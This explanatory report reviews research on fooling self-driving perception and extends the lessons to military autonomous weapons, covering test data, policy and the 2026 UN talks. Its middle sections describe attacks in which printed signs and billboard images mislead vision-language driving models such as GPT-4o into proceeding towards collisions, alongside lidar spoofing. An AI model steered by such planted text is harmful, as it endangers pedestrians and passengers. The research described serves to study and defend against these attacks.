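In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried to confuse a car on a private test road. The car, which had a lidar on its roof, drove at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while roadside equipment interfered with the lidar from as far as 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the detection software missed the pedestrian at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away. A car needs about 20 metres to brake from that speed, not counting reaction time.

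That car had a human driver, so the researchers also tested a vehicle driven by open-source software. Without interference, it stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car, but with interference it drove into it at about 5 km/h. In another test, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a nonexistent wall and stayed there until the attack ended.

Newer lidars are harder to deceive. Many vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats the false-wall attack, and some mark their pulses so that the sensor can recognise its own. Sato and colleagues developed a stronger attack for lidars that mark their pulses, and at 60 km/h it hid the pedestrian completely at distances beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres it succeeded 50 per cent of the time, but the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without any attack, so this result is not evidence that the attack worked at close range.

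None of these tests used a robotaxi, which would also have cameras and radar. Sato and colleagues think combining sensors helps but is far from a sufficient defence, because each type has its own weaknesses. An opponent can also exploit the rule for combining the sensors' readings. If one sensor can trigger the brakes, one false object stops the car, and if two must agree, hiding a real object from one of them may keep the car from braking. Designers usually choose between these rules by counting how often each error occurs by chance, but an opponent can deliberately cause the error that the rule handles worse.

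Cars can detect the interference more easily than they can see through it. Drowning out a lidar leaves a distinctive random pattern in its data, and Sato and colleagues recommend that cars check for this pattern and slow down if they find it. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) studied false lidar returns that corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position in *D-SLAMSpoof*. They could detect the attack by comparing that estimate with data from the vehicle's motion sensors, which a laser aimed at the lidar doesn't affect.

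### Written signs and vision-language models

Vision-language models can help a car handle strange scenes partly because they can read text, but this ability also gives an opponent a new way to influence the car.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested printed signs that people could also read. A model had to decide whether a small robotic vehicle should stop for another vehicle in its way. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly chose to go ahead 4 per cent of the time without a sign and about 90 per cent of the time with one. In one case it mentioned a possible collision in its written reasoning but still concluded that the sign made it safe to proceed.

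The researchers had to search for signs whose wording and appearance would mislead the model. In a driving simulation, two plainly worded signs failed because the model gave priority to the pedestrians on the crossing, but one of them worked after they changed its colours. InternVL, a smaller model, was harder to mislead than GPT-4o, which the researchers attribute to GPT-4o being better at reading. If they are right, improving a car's ability to read can help it in strange scenes but also make this attack easier. A car can't ignore all writing, because it may need to read a notice that a road is closed.

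An attacker could also use advertising space to confuse a car. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put specially designed images on a simulated bus shelter and a simulated billboard. Three camera-only driving models recommended accelerating towards a pedestrian or turning towards a barrier in most frames. The errors lasted for six to eight sampled frames in a row, or about three to four seconds, so software that ignores brief glitches would not have removed them. Designing each image took about 6,000 queries to a model.

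Driving software without a language model has a similar weakness. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patches on end-to-end planners, using recorded drives.

| Test | Measure | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o, robotic vehicle | Wrongly proceeds | 4% | 88 to 93% |
| Burbano and colleagues, InternVL, robotic vehicle | Wrongly proceeds | 17% | 42 to 54% |
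| Fernandez and colleagues, three models, simulation | Recommends the unsafe action | 4 to 6% | 74 to 76% |
| *Off the Rails*, one planner, recorded drives | Comes dangerously close to a collision | 4.9% | 22.8% |

These percentages measure different things, and none comes from a full-sized car on a road. Fernandez and colleagues deliberately chose models that use only cameras, so there was no lidar data to check the image against. The experiments also had no equivalent of the separate layer that checks each planned path in Waymo's design.

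An opponent may not need to know which model a car uses. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*, describe a contest in which 54 teams edited driving images to make models answer questions wrongly. The first round used a model the teams knew, and the second added a hidden one. The team that won the first round finished fifth in the second round, while a team in 18th place rose to second place after adopting methods meant to work on unfamiliar models. Text inside the images remained an effective way to mislead the models. Scores also depended on keeping changes to the image small, so they don't show how often the attacks succeeded.

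Some apparent attacks are really tests of ordinary brittleness. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) garbled the text commands to NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models, for example by scrambling words or changing capital letters. In simulation, this pushed the car significantly off its normal path in up to 72 per cent of drives. The text errors in those drives were random, so a bad speech transcription might have the same effect without any opponent. Simple text filtering removed much of the problem.

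### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In the summer of 2023 an activist group called Safe Street Rebel found that it could immobilise a Waymo or Cruise robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its hood. The car switched on its flashing lights and stayed where it was until someone removed the cone, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. The group did this dozens of times to protest against the expansion of robotaxi services.

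Mission Local (2023) followed four members who stopped three cars in one evening. On their best night they had stopped about ten, some more than once, and they reported that company staff could arrive within ten minutes. The two companies were running roughly 400 cars in the city at night, so the disruption was small. But the group needed no special equipment or knowledge of the software, and it showed others the method in a TikTok video (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*).

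It isn't clear why the cars stopped. Mission Local said the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency, but Waymo called the group's understanding of its cars incorrect, and neither company answered KQED's questions about it. The cone might have blocked a sensor, or the software might have registered an obstacle touching the car. In either case, stopping was reasonable. A human driver would also stop, but would then get out and remove the cone.

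The protesters had exploited one of the car's safety rules. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) reports nine similar weaknesses in three open-source planning programs. Harmless objects, such as cardboard boxes dumped off the road, could make a car excessively cautious. Making the software less cautious is also risky, as Waymo's collision with the utility pole in Phoenix showed.

Current evidence suggests that it is much easier to stop a self-driving car than to make it hit something. A cone was enough to stop one, but attacks that hid a pedestrian or produced a dangerous command needed special equipment or a long search. Researchers have shown those attacks mainly on single sensors, small vehicles and simulations. This difference is reassuring on a city street, where a stopped taxi is usually just a nuisance. It would be less reassuring for a military vehicle that has to keep moving, and soldiers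 in a trial have also deceived a military detector by simple means.

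## How a battlefield differs from a road, and which lessons carry over

Armed forces rarely publish how their AI systems fail, so Mary Cummings uses self-driving cars as a substitute. She was one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots before she became an engineering professor. The US Office of Naval Research partly funded her 2026 paper on cars and weapons, written for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

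In 2012, the United States defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator," according to the Federation of American Scientists. A semi-autonomous weapon needs a person to choose or approve the target.

### Cummings's argument

Cummings reasons roughly as follows:

1. Software that learns to interpret camera images is central to both self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.
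2. Weapons will therefore fail in similar ways. They will respond to things that aren't there, handle uncertainty badly, make bad plans and contain hidden faults.
3. The harm will be greater, and weapons move too fast for a person to supervise them as remote staff supervise robotaxis.
4. Developers discovered the commonest kinds of car crash only on real streets, so simulation alone won't reveal a weapon's hidden faults.
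5. A ban on AI in weapons is impractical, because the same AI can run a household device or plan an airliner's path.
6. Governments should instead build physical test ranges, agree on detailed test procedures and certify weapons before anyone uses them.

Cummings notes that the vast majority of AI in weapons still follows hand-written rules, so evidence from cars about learned vision applies mainly to weapons in development. But the car crashes also reveal faults in written rules, and a weapon with no learned parts could have similar ones. In Tempe, a rule discarded Elaine Herzberg's past movement whenever the software reclassified her. In Atlanta, a rule against blocking buses outweighed the requirement to stay stopped for one.

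The kinds of failure seen on roads carry over to war better than their frequencies do. Cummings classes half of the California crashes as possible false detections because another vehicle hit the automated car from behind, which can't happen to a missile. A false detection also makes a car brake, whereas it may make a weapon fire. Making a detector respond to weaker evidence therefore makes a weapon more dangerous, even though it makes a car more cautious.

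Uber's and Cruise's software both tracked objects over time, and both crashes involved particular faults in the tracking or in how the software used it. Cummings's claim that the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian because computer-vision AI has no memory and "forgot" her is therefore too general. Engineers can find and correct specific faults like these, so the crashes are stronger evidence for her case for testing than for her view that the technology is unfit.

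Her argument for physical tests has a gap, though. The car faults she describes were found on public streets, where people behaved as they liked. A test range is more like the closed course where Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies. For a weapon, the equivalent of a public street is a war. Tests also cover only the conditions that testers choose. Ford's Mach-E did well in tests where it approached stopped cars at up to about 50 mph, but two Mach-Es then hit stopped cars while travelling at more than 70 mph.

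The rule of three shows how much testing a certificate would need. If a weapon completes 300 trials without attacking a wrong target, its makers can be 95 per cent confident that it would attack one in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, but only in the conditions they tested. Five kinds of target, four kinds of weather and three kinds of terrain make 60 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 18,000 trials. A software update could then make many of those results out of date.

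### Her figures on generative AI

Cummings is most critical of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. She charts AI systems by how much harm they could do and how "non-deterministic" they are, meaning how much their output can vary for the same input. Generative AI in weapons ranks highest on both.

Her evidence is old for a fast-moving field. She cites research in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, struggled to plan a path across a grid, and gives 53 per cent as its best accuracy in spatial reasoning. But her reference for that figure is a 2023 study of models that draw pictures from written descriptions, which is a different task from interpreting a scene.

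She also says, citing studies from 2024, that generative AI can't reliably solve mathematical problems, but that is no longer a fair description. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of the six problems.

Her concern about vision and reliability is harder to dismiss. A model that can solve an Olympiad problem may still misread a blurred image, and the models that Xie and colleagues tested on driving scenes often gave plausible answers even when they were given no image. Newer models have since come out, and these tests don't show how reliable those would be.

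Non-determinism is also a poor guide to brittleness. Uber's rule for discarding an object's history would have behaved the same way every time, but it was still a bad rule. Random variation makes testing harder because a model can pass by luck. Yet a weapon with no random variation could still fail whenever a scene differed slightly from the tests.

In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

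### Road and battlefield compared

| Factor | Road | Battlefield | What happens to the civilian finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of inputs | Streets and vehicles change slowly | Smoke, rubble and camouflage can change a scene in minutes | Brittleness gets worse |
| Maps | Companies map streets and can quickly put some off limits | Front lines move, and jamming can hide a weapon's own position | Holds for fixed areas, lapses near a moving front |
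| Training data | Millions of miles of recorded driving | Few recordings of enemy equipment in combat | The long tail gets worse |
| Feedback after errors | Sensor logs, cameras and witnesses | The weapon and the witnesses may not survive | Quick discovery and repair mostly lapse |
| Sensor damage | Dirt, glare and weather | The same, plus blast, lasers and jamming | Gets worse |
| Adapting enemy | Researchers and a few protesters | An organised opponent who may capture the weapon | Gets much worse |
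| Contact with a human | Usually a working data link | A link that the enemy tries to cut | Gets worse |
| Identical copies | A company can stop or update its whole fleet | Nobody may be able to reach a weapon after launch | Holds, with greater harm |

### Unfamiliar scenes and scarce data

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, yet they later mishandled school buses, floods and freeway closures. No army has that much data from combat. An army's pictures of enemy vehicles may come from parades, exercises and satellites, but their crews cover them in combat with netting, branches and metal cages. Simulated images can fill some of the gaps, but only for changes somebody has thought of.

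The surroundings can also change after a weapon has been launched. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists this as one cause of failure and a change in the context for lethal force as another. If soldiers surrender while a weapon is on its way to attack them, the weapon could label every object correctly and still carry out an attack that has become unlawful. A taxi ride rarely becomes wrong to complete after it has begun, so car crashes offer little evidence about this problem.

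Maps help less near a moving front. Waymo could keep its cars off freeways because freeways don't move and the cars can determine their own position. A military can set a similar boundary around a stretch of sea. On land, its map of the line between its own troops and the enemy's may be hours out of date, and jamming may prevent a weapon from detecting which side of the line it is on.

Impaired sensors are harder to handle in war for a similar reason. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Full Self-Driving either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or alerted the driver too late. Shrapnel, smoke and lasers can impair a camera in ways that carmakers have not had to plan for. A weapon can hold fire or turn back when its view deteriorates, but only if it detects the deterioration.

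### Errors that leave no record

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known school bus violation on the day it happened, and the company finished updating its cars 56 days later. Waymo could do this because the cars survived with their sensor logs, and because police, passengers and bus cameras recorded further violations.

A munition that explodes destroys its own sensors, although it may transmit images first. An attack on the wrong target can also look like a success, because a civilian truck burns much as a military one does. If the weapon ignores a real target, it may leave no sign that it made a decision. To estimate how often either error happens, an army needs an independent observer, such as a second drone overhead. Forces in a long war can arrange such observation and may then correct faults quickly, but their records will still contain more observed attacks than unobserved ones.

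The lack of feedback also limits what outsiders can know. NHTSA publishes recall filings that describe the fault and give the number of vehicles involved. But the Pentagon has repeatedly declined to say which weapons have gone through its review for autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). An army has good reasons to hide a weapon's weaknesses from an enemy, but this secrecy also prevents independent engineers from learning about them.

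### An enemy who learns

UNIDIR lists jamming, spoofing (false signals), the use of civilians as shields and "behavioural hacking" among the causes of failure. In behavioural hacking, an opponent learns how a weapon reacts and then triggers a harmful reaction without touching the weapon's software. The San Francisco protesters did much the same when they stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on the hoods.

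The civilian experiments suggest that keeping software secret offers some protection. Most of Wang and colleagues' attempts to hide road signs from commercial cars failed, perhaps partly because they had designed the patterns using other software. But this protection may last only until the enemy captures a working weapon. Its soldiers can then practise on the weapon until they find a trick that works, and use that trick against every copy until the maker changes the software.

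Each repair to a weapon helps only until the enemy finds another weakness. The weapon's safety depends on which side adapts faster, and no test completed before the war can measure that.

### Links, copies and the time to intervene

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, offers a useful way to compare control arrangements. Paul Scharre, of the US think tank Center for a New American Security, defines a weapon's "damage potential" as the harm it could do between starting to fail and a person correcting it. This depends on the task, the surroundings and how much control people keep:

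- A semi-autonomous weapon stops and waits for approval before each attack.
- A supervised weapon continues unless a person intervenes.
- With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody can intervene in time.

A simple calculation shows why delay and copying matter so much. Suppose *n* identical weapons all misread the same object as a target. Each carries *m* munitions and can make *r* attacks an hour, and their operators need *t* hours to stop them. The number of wrong attacks could reach:

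*n* × the smaller of *m* and *rt*

In an invented example, 50 drones carry four munitions each and can attack every ten minutes. They could make 50 wrong attacks if the operators stop them after ten minutes, but 200 if jamming cuts the link for an hour, which is long enough to use every munition. Few situations would confuse every drone at once, but Scharre warns of this kind of outcome, including "mass fratricide", in which many weapons attack friendly forces.

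The towed pickup in Phoenix and the San Francisco blackout support his concern about copies. But Waymo could suspend its service during the blackout, whereas an army may be unable to recall a weapon it launched without a communications link.

For Scharre, a person who approves each attack is a natural fail-safe. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini also want a person in that role, and draw on adversarial examples to argue that a machine may make mistakes no human would make. UNIDIR, however, argues that teams of people and machines would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm. It cites aerospace research in which more automation sometimes increased operators' workload and left them less aware of what was happening.

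The car cases mostly support UNIDIR here. The operator in Tempe was not watching the road, and the remote assistant in Austin wrongly told a car that had stopped for a school bus that the bus's signals were off. A person is a good fail-safe only if they have enough time and some information that doesn't come from the machine's interpretation. An officer who has five seconds to give approval, based on a blurred image with a box labelled "tank", has neither.

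Both authors also borrow the theory of "normal accidents", under which accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that trouble in one part immediately affects the next. Waymo's school bus fault fits the part about complexity, since a new prediction method interfered with an old rule about buses. But inevitable accidents can still be rare. Waymo's cars are complex too, and they injure people far less often than human drivers do. The theory is more useful as a warning about how large an accident could be, such as UNIDIR's example of a "flash war", in which automated systems interact in ways nobody intended.

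### Narrower tasks in emptier places

A weapon may have a much simpler task than a self-driving car, though the comparison so far has favored cars. A weapon that attacks warships on the open sea has far fewer kinds of object to tell apart than a robotaxi, which has to deal with children, cyclists, roadworks and police officers. Scharre thought in 2016 that militaries could already use autonomous weapons lawfully in some situations, such as against military vehicles or under the sea with no civilians present, if they sufficiently restricted when and where the weapons operated.

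An emptier setting helps even if the detector is no better. Suppose a detector recognises 90 per cent of enemy tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for tanks:

| Setting | Enemy tanks | Other vehicles | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy district | 10 | 990 | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| Cleared military zone | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 99% |

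A weapon that would be indefensible in the busy district might be acceptable in the cleared zone. Crash records from city streets are therefore weak evidence about a weapon that works only in empty places. This advantage lasts only while the place stays empty, and an enemy who knows the weapon's limits can move among civilians or bring in decoys.

Missile defence is another narrow task. An incoming missile is fast and flies in a way few other things do, and there may be no time to consult a person. But friendly aircraft may be in the same airspace, so the detector still has to distinguish targets from things the system must not attack.

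### Holding fire

A car in traffic has no harmless default. If it stops, another vehicle may hit it or an ambulance may get stuck behind it, and if it pulls over, it may drag someone trapped underneath. A weapon can often hold fire when the situation is unclear, which makes uncertainty easier to handle in war than on a road.

How good this default is depends on what happens if the target was real. Let *q* be the chance that an object is a proper target, *V* the harm that follows from letting a real target go, and *H* the harm from attacking a wrong one. On expected harm alone, the weapon should fire only when *qV* is greater than (1 − *q*)*H*, which means:

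*q* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *V*)

If a wrong attack would be 19 times as harmful as a missed opportunity, a weapon should fire only when there is more than a 95 per cent chance that it has identified the target correctly. This might apply to a drone looking for supply trucks, because it or another drone can usually try again. For a ship under missile attack, failing to fire may be 19 times as harmful as firing wrongly, in which case the ship should fire at anything with more than a 5 per cent chance of being a missile. Attackers cannot rely on this arithmetic alone, because the law of war also requires them to do what they feasibly can to verify that a target is military.

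Holding fire also fails as a safeguard when the weapon does not detect that its classification is uncertain. A classifier can give a confident label to something unlike any of its training examples, so a rule to fire only above 95 per cent confidence might not stop the weapon from firing. An enemy could also exploit the rule, for example by painting tanks so that the software's confidence always stays below the threshold. A weapon that holds fire too often is useless to the army that bought it, which will be tempted to lower the threshold.

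### Risk, and the mistakes of soldiers

Armies accept risks that road regulators do not. Waymo recalled about 1,200 robotaxis after 16 low-speed collisions that injured nobody, while an army may keep using a missile that often misses. An army might reasonably accept a detector that overlooks a third of enemy tanks if the alternative is sending soldiers to destroy them at close range. The case for accepting errors is much weaker when the detector mistakes something else for an enemy tank, because commanders can accept danger to their own troops, but nearby civilians have not agreed to any.

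Scharre points out that human soldiers also kill civilians and their own side by accident, and sometimes commit atrocities deliberately. He expects that autonomous systems may outperform people in normal conditions but fail badly outside them. Waymo's record partly supports this, since its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers but have repeatedly had trouble in unusual scenes. Nobody can yet make the same comparison for weapons, because armies do not publish how many opportunities for error their soldiers or their machines had.

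Even if soldiers and machines had equal error rates, identical machines would be more likely to make many errors at once. Suppose 100 soldiers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking a wrong target. On average one of them will, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in ten million. Now suppose 100 identical weapons encounter the same scene, with a 1 per cent chance that they all misread it. The average is still one wrong attack, but there is a 1 per cent chance of 100. Soldiers' errors are not fully independent, since they share orders, training and fear, but soldiers usually differ from one another more than copies of a program do.

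### Ban, certify or keep a person in control

People who accept much of this evidence still disagree about what to do. Cummings wants certification instead of a general ban, but she calls generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons and in 2025 published *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control*. Scharre concludes that testing and training can reduce the risk but not eliminate it, and he prefers teams of people and machines whenever possible. Campaigners such as Stop Killer Robots want a treaty.

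Cummings makes a weak argument that a ban is impractical because AI has so many civilian uses. A treaty can ban one use of a technology without banning the technology itself. A 1995 international protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people, yet lasers remain legal in surgery and in robotaxi lidar. She also points out that countries can stay out of a ban, as some did with the Ottawa Convention on landmines. That does limit what a ban can achieve, but countries can also stay out of the shared testing programme she proposes.

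Verification is a more serious obstacle, because inspectors can't see from outside whether a drone's settings have been changed so that it no longer needs a person's approval. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some US weapons that could act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy requires a person to approve each attack. NHTSA avoids a similar problem with cars by classifying each system according to what its finished version will do.

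The disagreement depends partly on whether testers can find most of a weapon's dangerous failures before an army uses it in war. If they can, certification might be enough. But the experiments on signs, lidars and language models suggest that an enemy can always find more, in which case it is safer to limit where and against what an army may use the weapon.

### Operating limits for weapons

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has proposed limits on autonomous weapons that resemble a self-driving car's operating limits. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that attack people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For the rest, it proposes limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. It also wants armies to use them only where there are no civilians and where a person can supervise them and switch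 them off.

Limits on targets and area work by changing the mix of objects the weapon meets, as in the cleared military zone. A limit on duration helps keep that mix from changing, and it also reduces the number of wrong attacks. If ten civilian vehicles enter the zone each hour and the detector mistakes 1 per cent of them for tanks, the weapon would make an average of 0.1 wrong attacks in an hour and 2.4 in a day. A shorter mission also gives the enemy less time to learn how the weapon reacts.

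Road experience gives some reason to trust such limits and some reason for caution. Waymo narrowed its cars' limits on the day of the San Antonio flood, but some of its cars drove into floods again within weeks, because a limit helps only if somebody knows where the hazard is. How a limit is enforced also matters. Uber's software kept its test car to mapped roads, but the operator had to follow the weather limits. A weapon whose software enforces its boundary and time limit is safer than one whose crew has to remember them, at least while the weapon can work out its position.

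US policy relies more on procedures. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires testing and evaluation, and people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders and operators must use the weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war and safety rules. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added a flowchart of approval decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

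The directive requires testing, but it has no specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. An official could therefore satisfy it with tests that cover too few conditions. Cummings adds that the US government has greatly reduced the workforce that tests and evaluates AI.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. Yearly review suits software that keeps changing, but it may be too slow for faults like Waymo's school bus error, which appeared and spread within weeks of an update. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that links the steps from finding a target to attacking it. UNIDIR raised a related concern ten years earlier. If a program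 chooses targets and plans strikes before launch, a definition that covers only what the weapon does after launch may miss the most important errors.

### The UN talks of November 2026

No international agreement yet sets operating limits for autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed the subject for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by 2026. On 21 November, the convention's review conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

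The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reported that around 100 countries had backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any single country can block a decision, including the countries that build the weapons. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, by contrast, could bar Waymo from freeways without Waymo's consent.

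The wording grew weaker during the last night. At about 2 a.m. the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The deleted phrase would have covered the kind of limits that the ICRC proposes. Countries may still include such limits in the accord, but the text no longer commits them to try.

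The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, writing in a newsletter from the advocacy group Lex International, concludes that countries that want such rules will now have to pursue them outside the convention.

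## What trials and wartime use of military systems show

Public evidence about military AI is scarce and uneven in quality. The Pentagon's test office publishes findings, but they cover all kinds of weapons, not only those that use AI. Named officials have described a few trials. Most of what outsiders know about military AI in Ukraine comes from journalists, soldiers and drone makers, and the best-known story about fooling a military detector is an anecdote. The trials mostly support Cummings's argument from self-driving cars, but Ukraine's self-guiding drones have done better than that argument would suggest.

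### Missiles from a new angle

An experimental US Air Force target-recognition program worked well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but reported 90 per cent confidence. A crew that relied on that figure would greatly underestimate how often the program was wrong. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, disclosed the result in 2021, according to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

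Simpson is a fairly strong source, because he was a named official with no obvious reason to make the program look bad. But the article doesn't give the number of images or the first sensor's exact score. It calls the change a "subtle tweak", although the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, so outsiders can't tell which mattered most.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The data explains the program's wrong answers better than it explains its confidence in them, because a program that stays 90 per cent confident on unfamiliar data is itself flawed. More data would help with both problems, but pictures of enemy missiles are hard to get.

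### Marines in a cardboard box

Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* tells an anecdote about a robot that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built to detect approaching people and warn infantry squads. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him.

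Scharre heard this from Phil Root, a DARPA official. DARPA (2019) confirms that Root managed the program, called Squad X, and that it held field tests with Marines in California. The account of the contest itself still depends on Root's recollection. The result shows that the detector was poor against these tricks, but eight attempts are too few to show how poor. A detector that caught 30 per cent of such approaches would still miss all eight about 6 per cent of the time.

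The Marines had spent six days providing the examples the detector learned from, an advantage most opponents lack. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not represent what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since. A broader training set would probably help a detector recognize a person doing somersaults. Detecting a person moving under a box is harder, because a detector that reports every moving object would also report dogs and blowing rubbish.

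### Driving without a map

DARPA's RACER program, which began in 2021, produced software that drives vehicles off-road without GPS or a mapped route. In October 2025 Army engineers in Texas used a large RACER vehicle with a rocket-propelled explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. The next month, soldiers playing the enemy in a live exercise in California sent smaller RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance, according to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026).

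This is some evidence against brittleness, since the vehicles coped with rough ground that nobody had mapped for them. The software also accounts for its own uncertainty. DARPA's article compares it to a driver who slows down on seeing a badly parked car and some traffic cones. Uber's software in Tempe did not slow the car in response to a label that kept changing.

The evidence comes from DARPA, which ran the program, in an article that also invites private investment. DARPA does not give the distance driven or the number of times a person had to intervene. The task was easier than city driving in one respect, because a vehicle in open country meets few pedestrians. Stuart Young, the program manager, says that retraining a model for a new environment now takes a day instead of weeks. That is a big improvement, but it suggests that the software still needs retraining when the terrain changes.

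### The Pentagon's test office

The strongest official source is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which judges whether US weapons would work in combat. Its results for the 2025 fiscal year, in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), were mixed:

| Judgement | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective in its missions | 4 of 11 systems (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
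| Suitable (reliable, safe and usable) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

These figures cannot show that AI weapons do worse than others, because they cover all kinds of equipment. The samples are also small. If 53 per cent of systems were still effective on average, a result of 4 or fewer out of 11 would occur by chance about one time in five.

The reasons tests fell short are more relevant to brittleness. DOT&E rated only 16 of 26 test efforts fully adequate. Some used equipment that differed from the version soldiers would receive, and some lacked realism because of test-range limits. Test plans also often left out some conditions, including arctic and tropical ones, much as the tests of Ford's Mach-E left out highway speeds. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that black-box software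 and AI components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

Maven, a system the US military uses to find and rank targets, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Air Force Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. They fit the expectation that performance drops sharply when the input deteriorates. But the article gives no score for analysts in bad weather, so we can't tell whether the software lost more accuracy than people did. Maven may also have improved in the more than two years since Bloomberg published the data.

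### Drones that finish the attack themselves

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by live video. Jamming can cut the radio link, and so can a hill or building as the drone descends. With self-guidance, the pilot marks a target while the link works. The software then tracks that object from one video frame to the next and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails.

Sources for the hit rates vary in quality. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an unnamed official's estimate from 2024. RBC-Ukraine cites test data from the French newspaper Le Monde. The least reliable figure, in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated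 by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, comes from a Russian Telegram channel.

| Drone | Reported hits | Original source | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manually flown | 10 to 20% | Interviews | CSIS |
| Manually flown | 30 to 50% | Unnamed official | GZERO Media |
| With autonomous navigation | 70 to 80% | Interviews | CSIS |
| Self-guided for the last 400 to 500 metres | First 10 test launches out of 10 | Test data | RBC-Ukraine |
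| Hornet, a mid-range attack drone | Above 80% | Russian Telegram channel | Modern Ghana |

CSIS concludes that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed. If the higher figure for manual drones is used, a strike would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely to succeed. A "hit" in these interviews could also mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target. Still, every source shows an improvement. The CSIS figures also fit its finding that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine, because the average number needed is 1 divided by the hit rate, or about 1.3 at 75 per cent.

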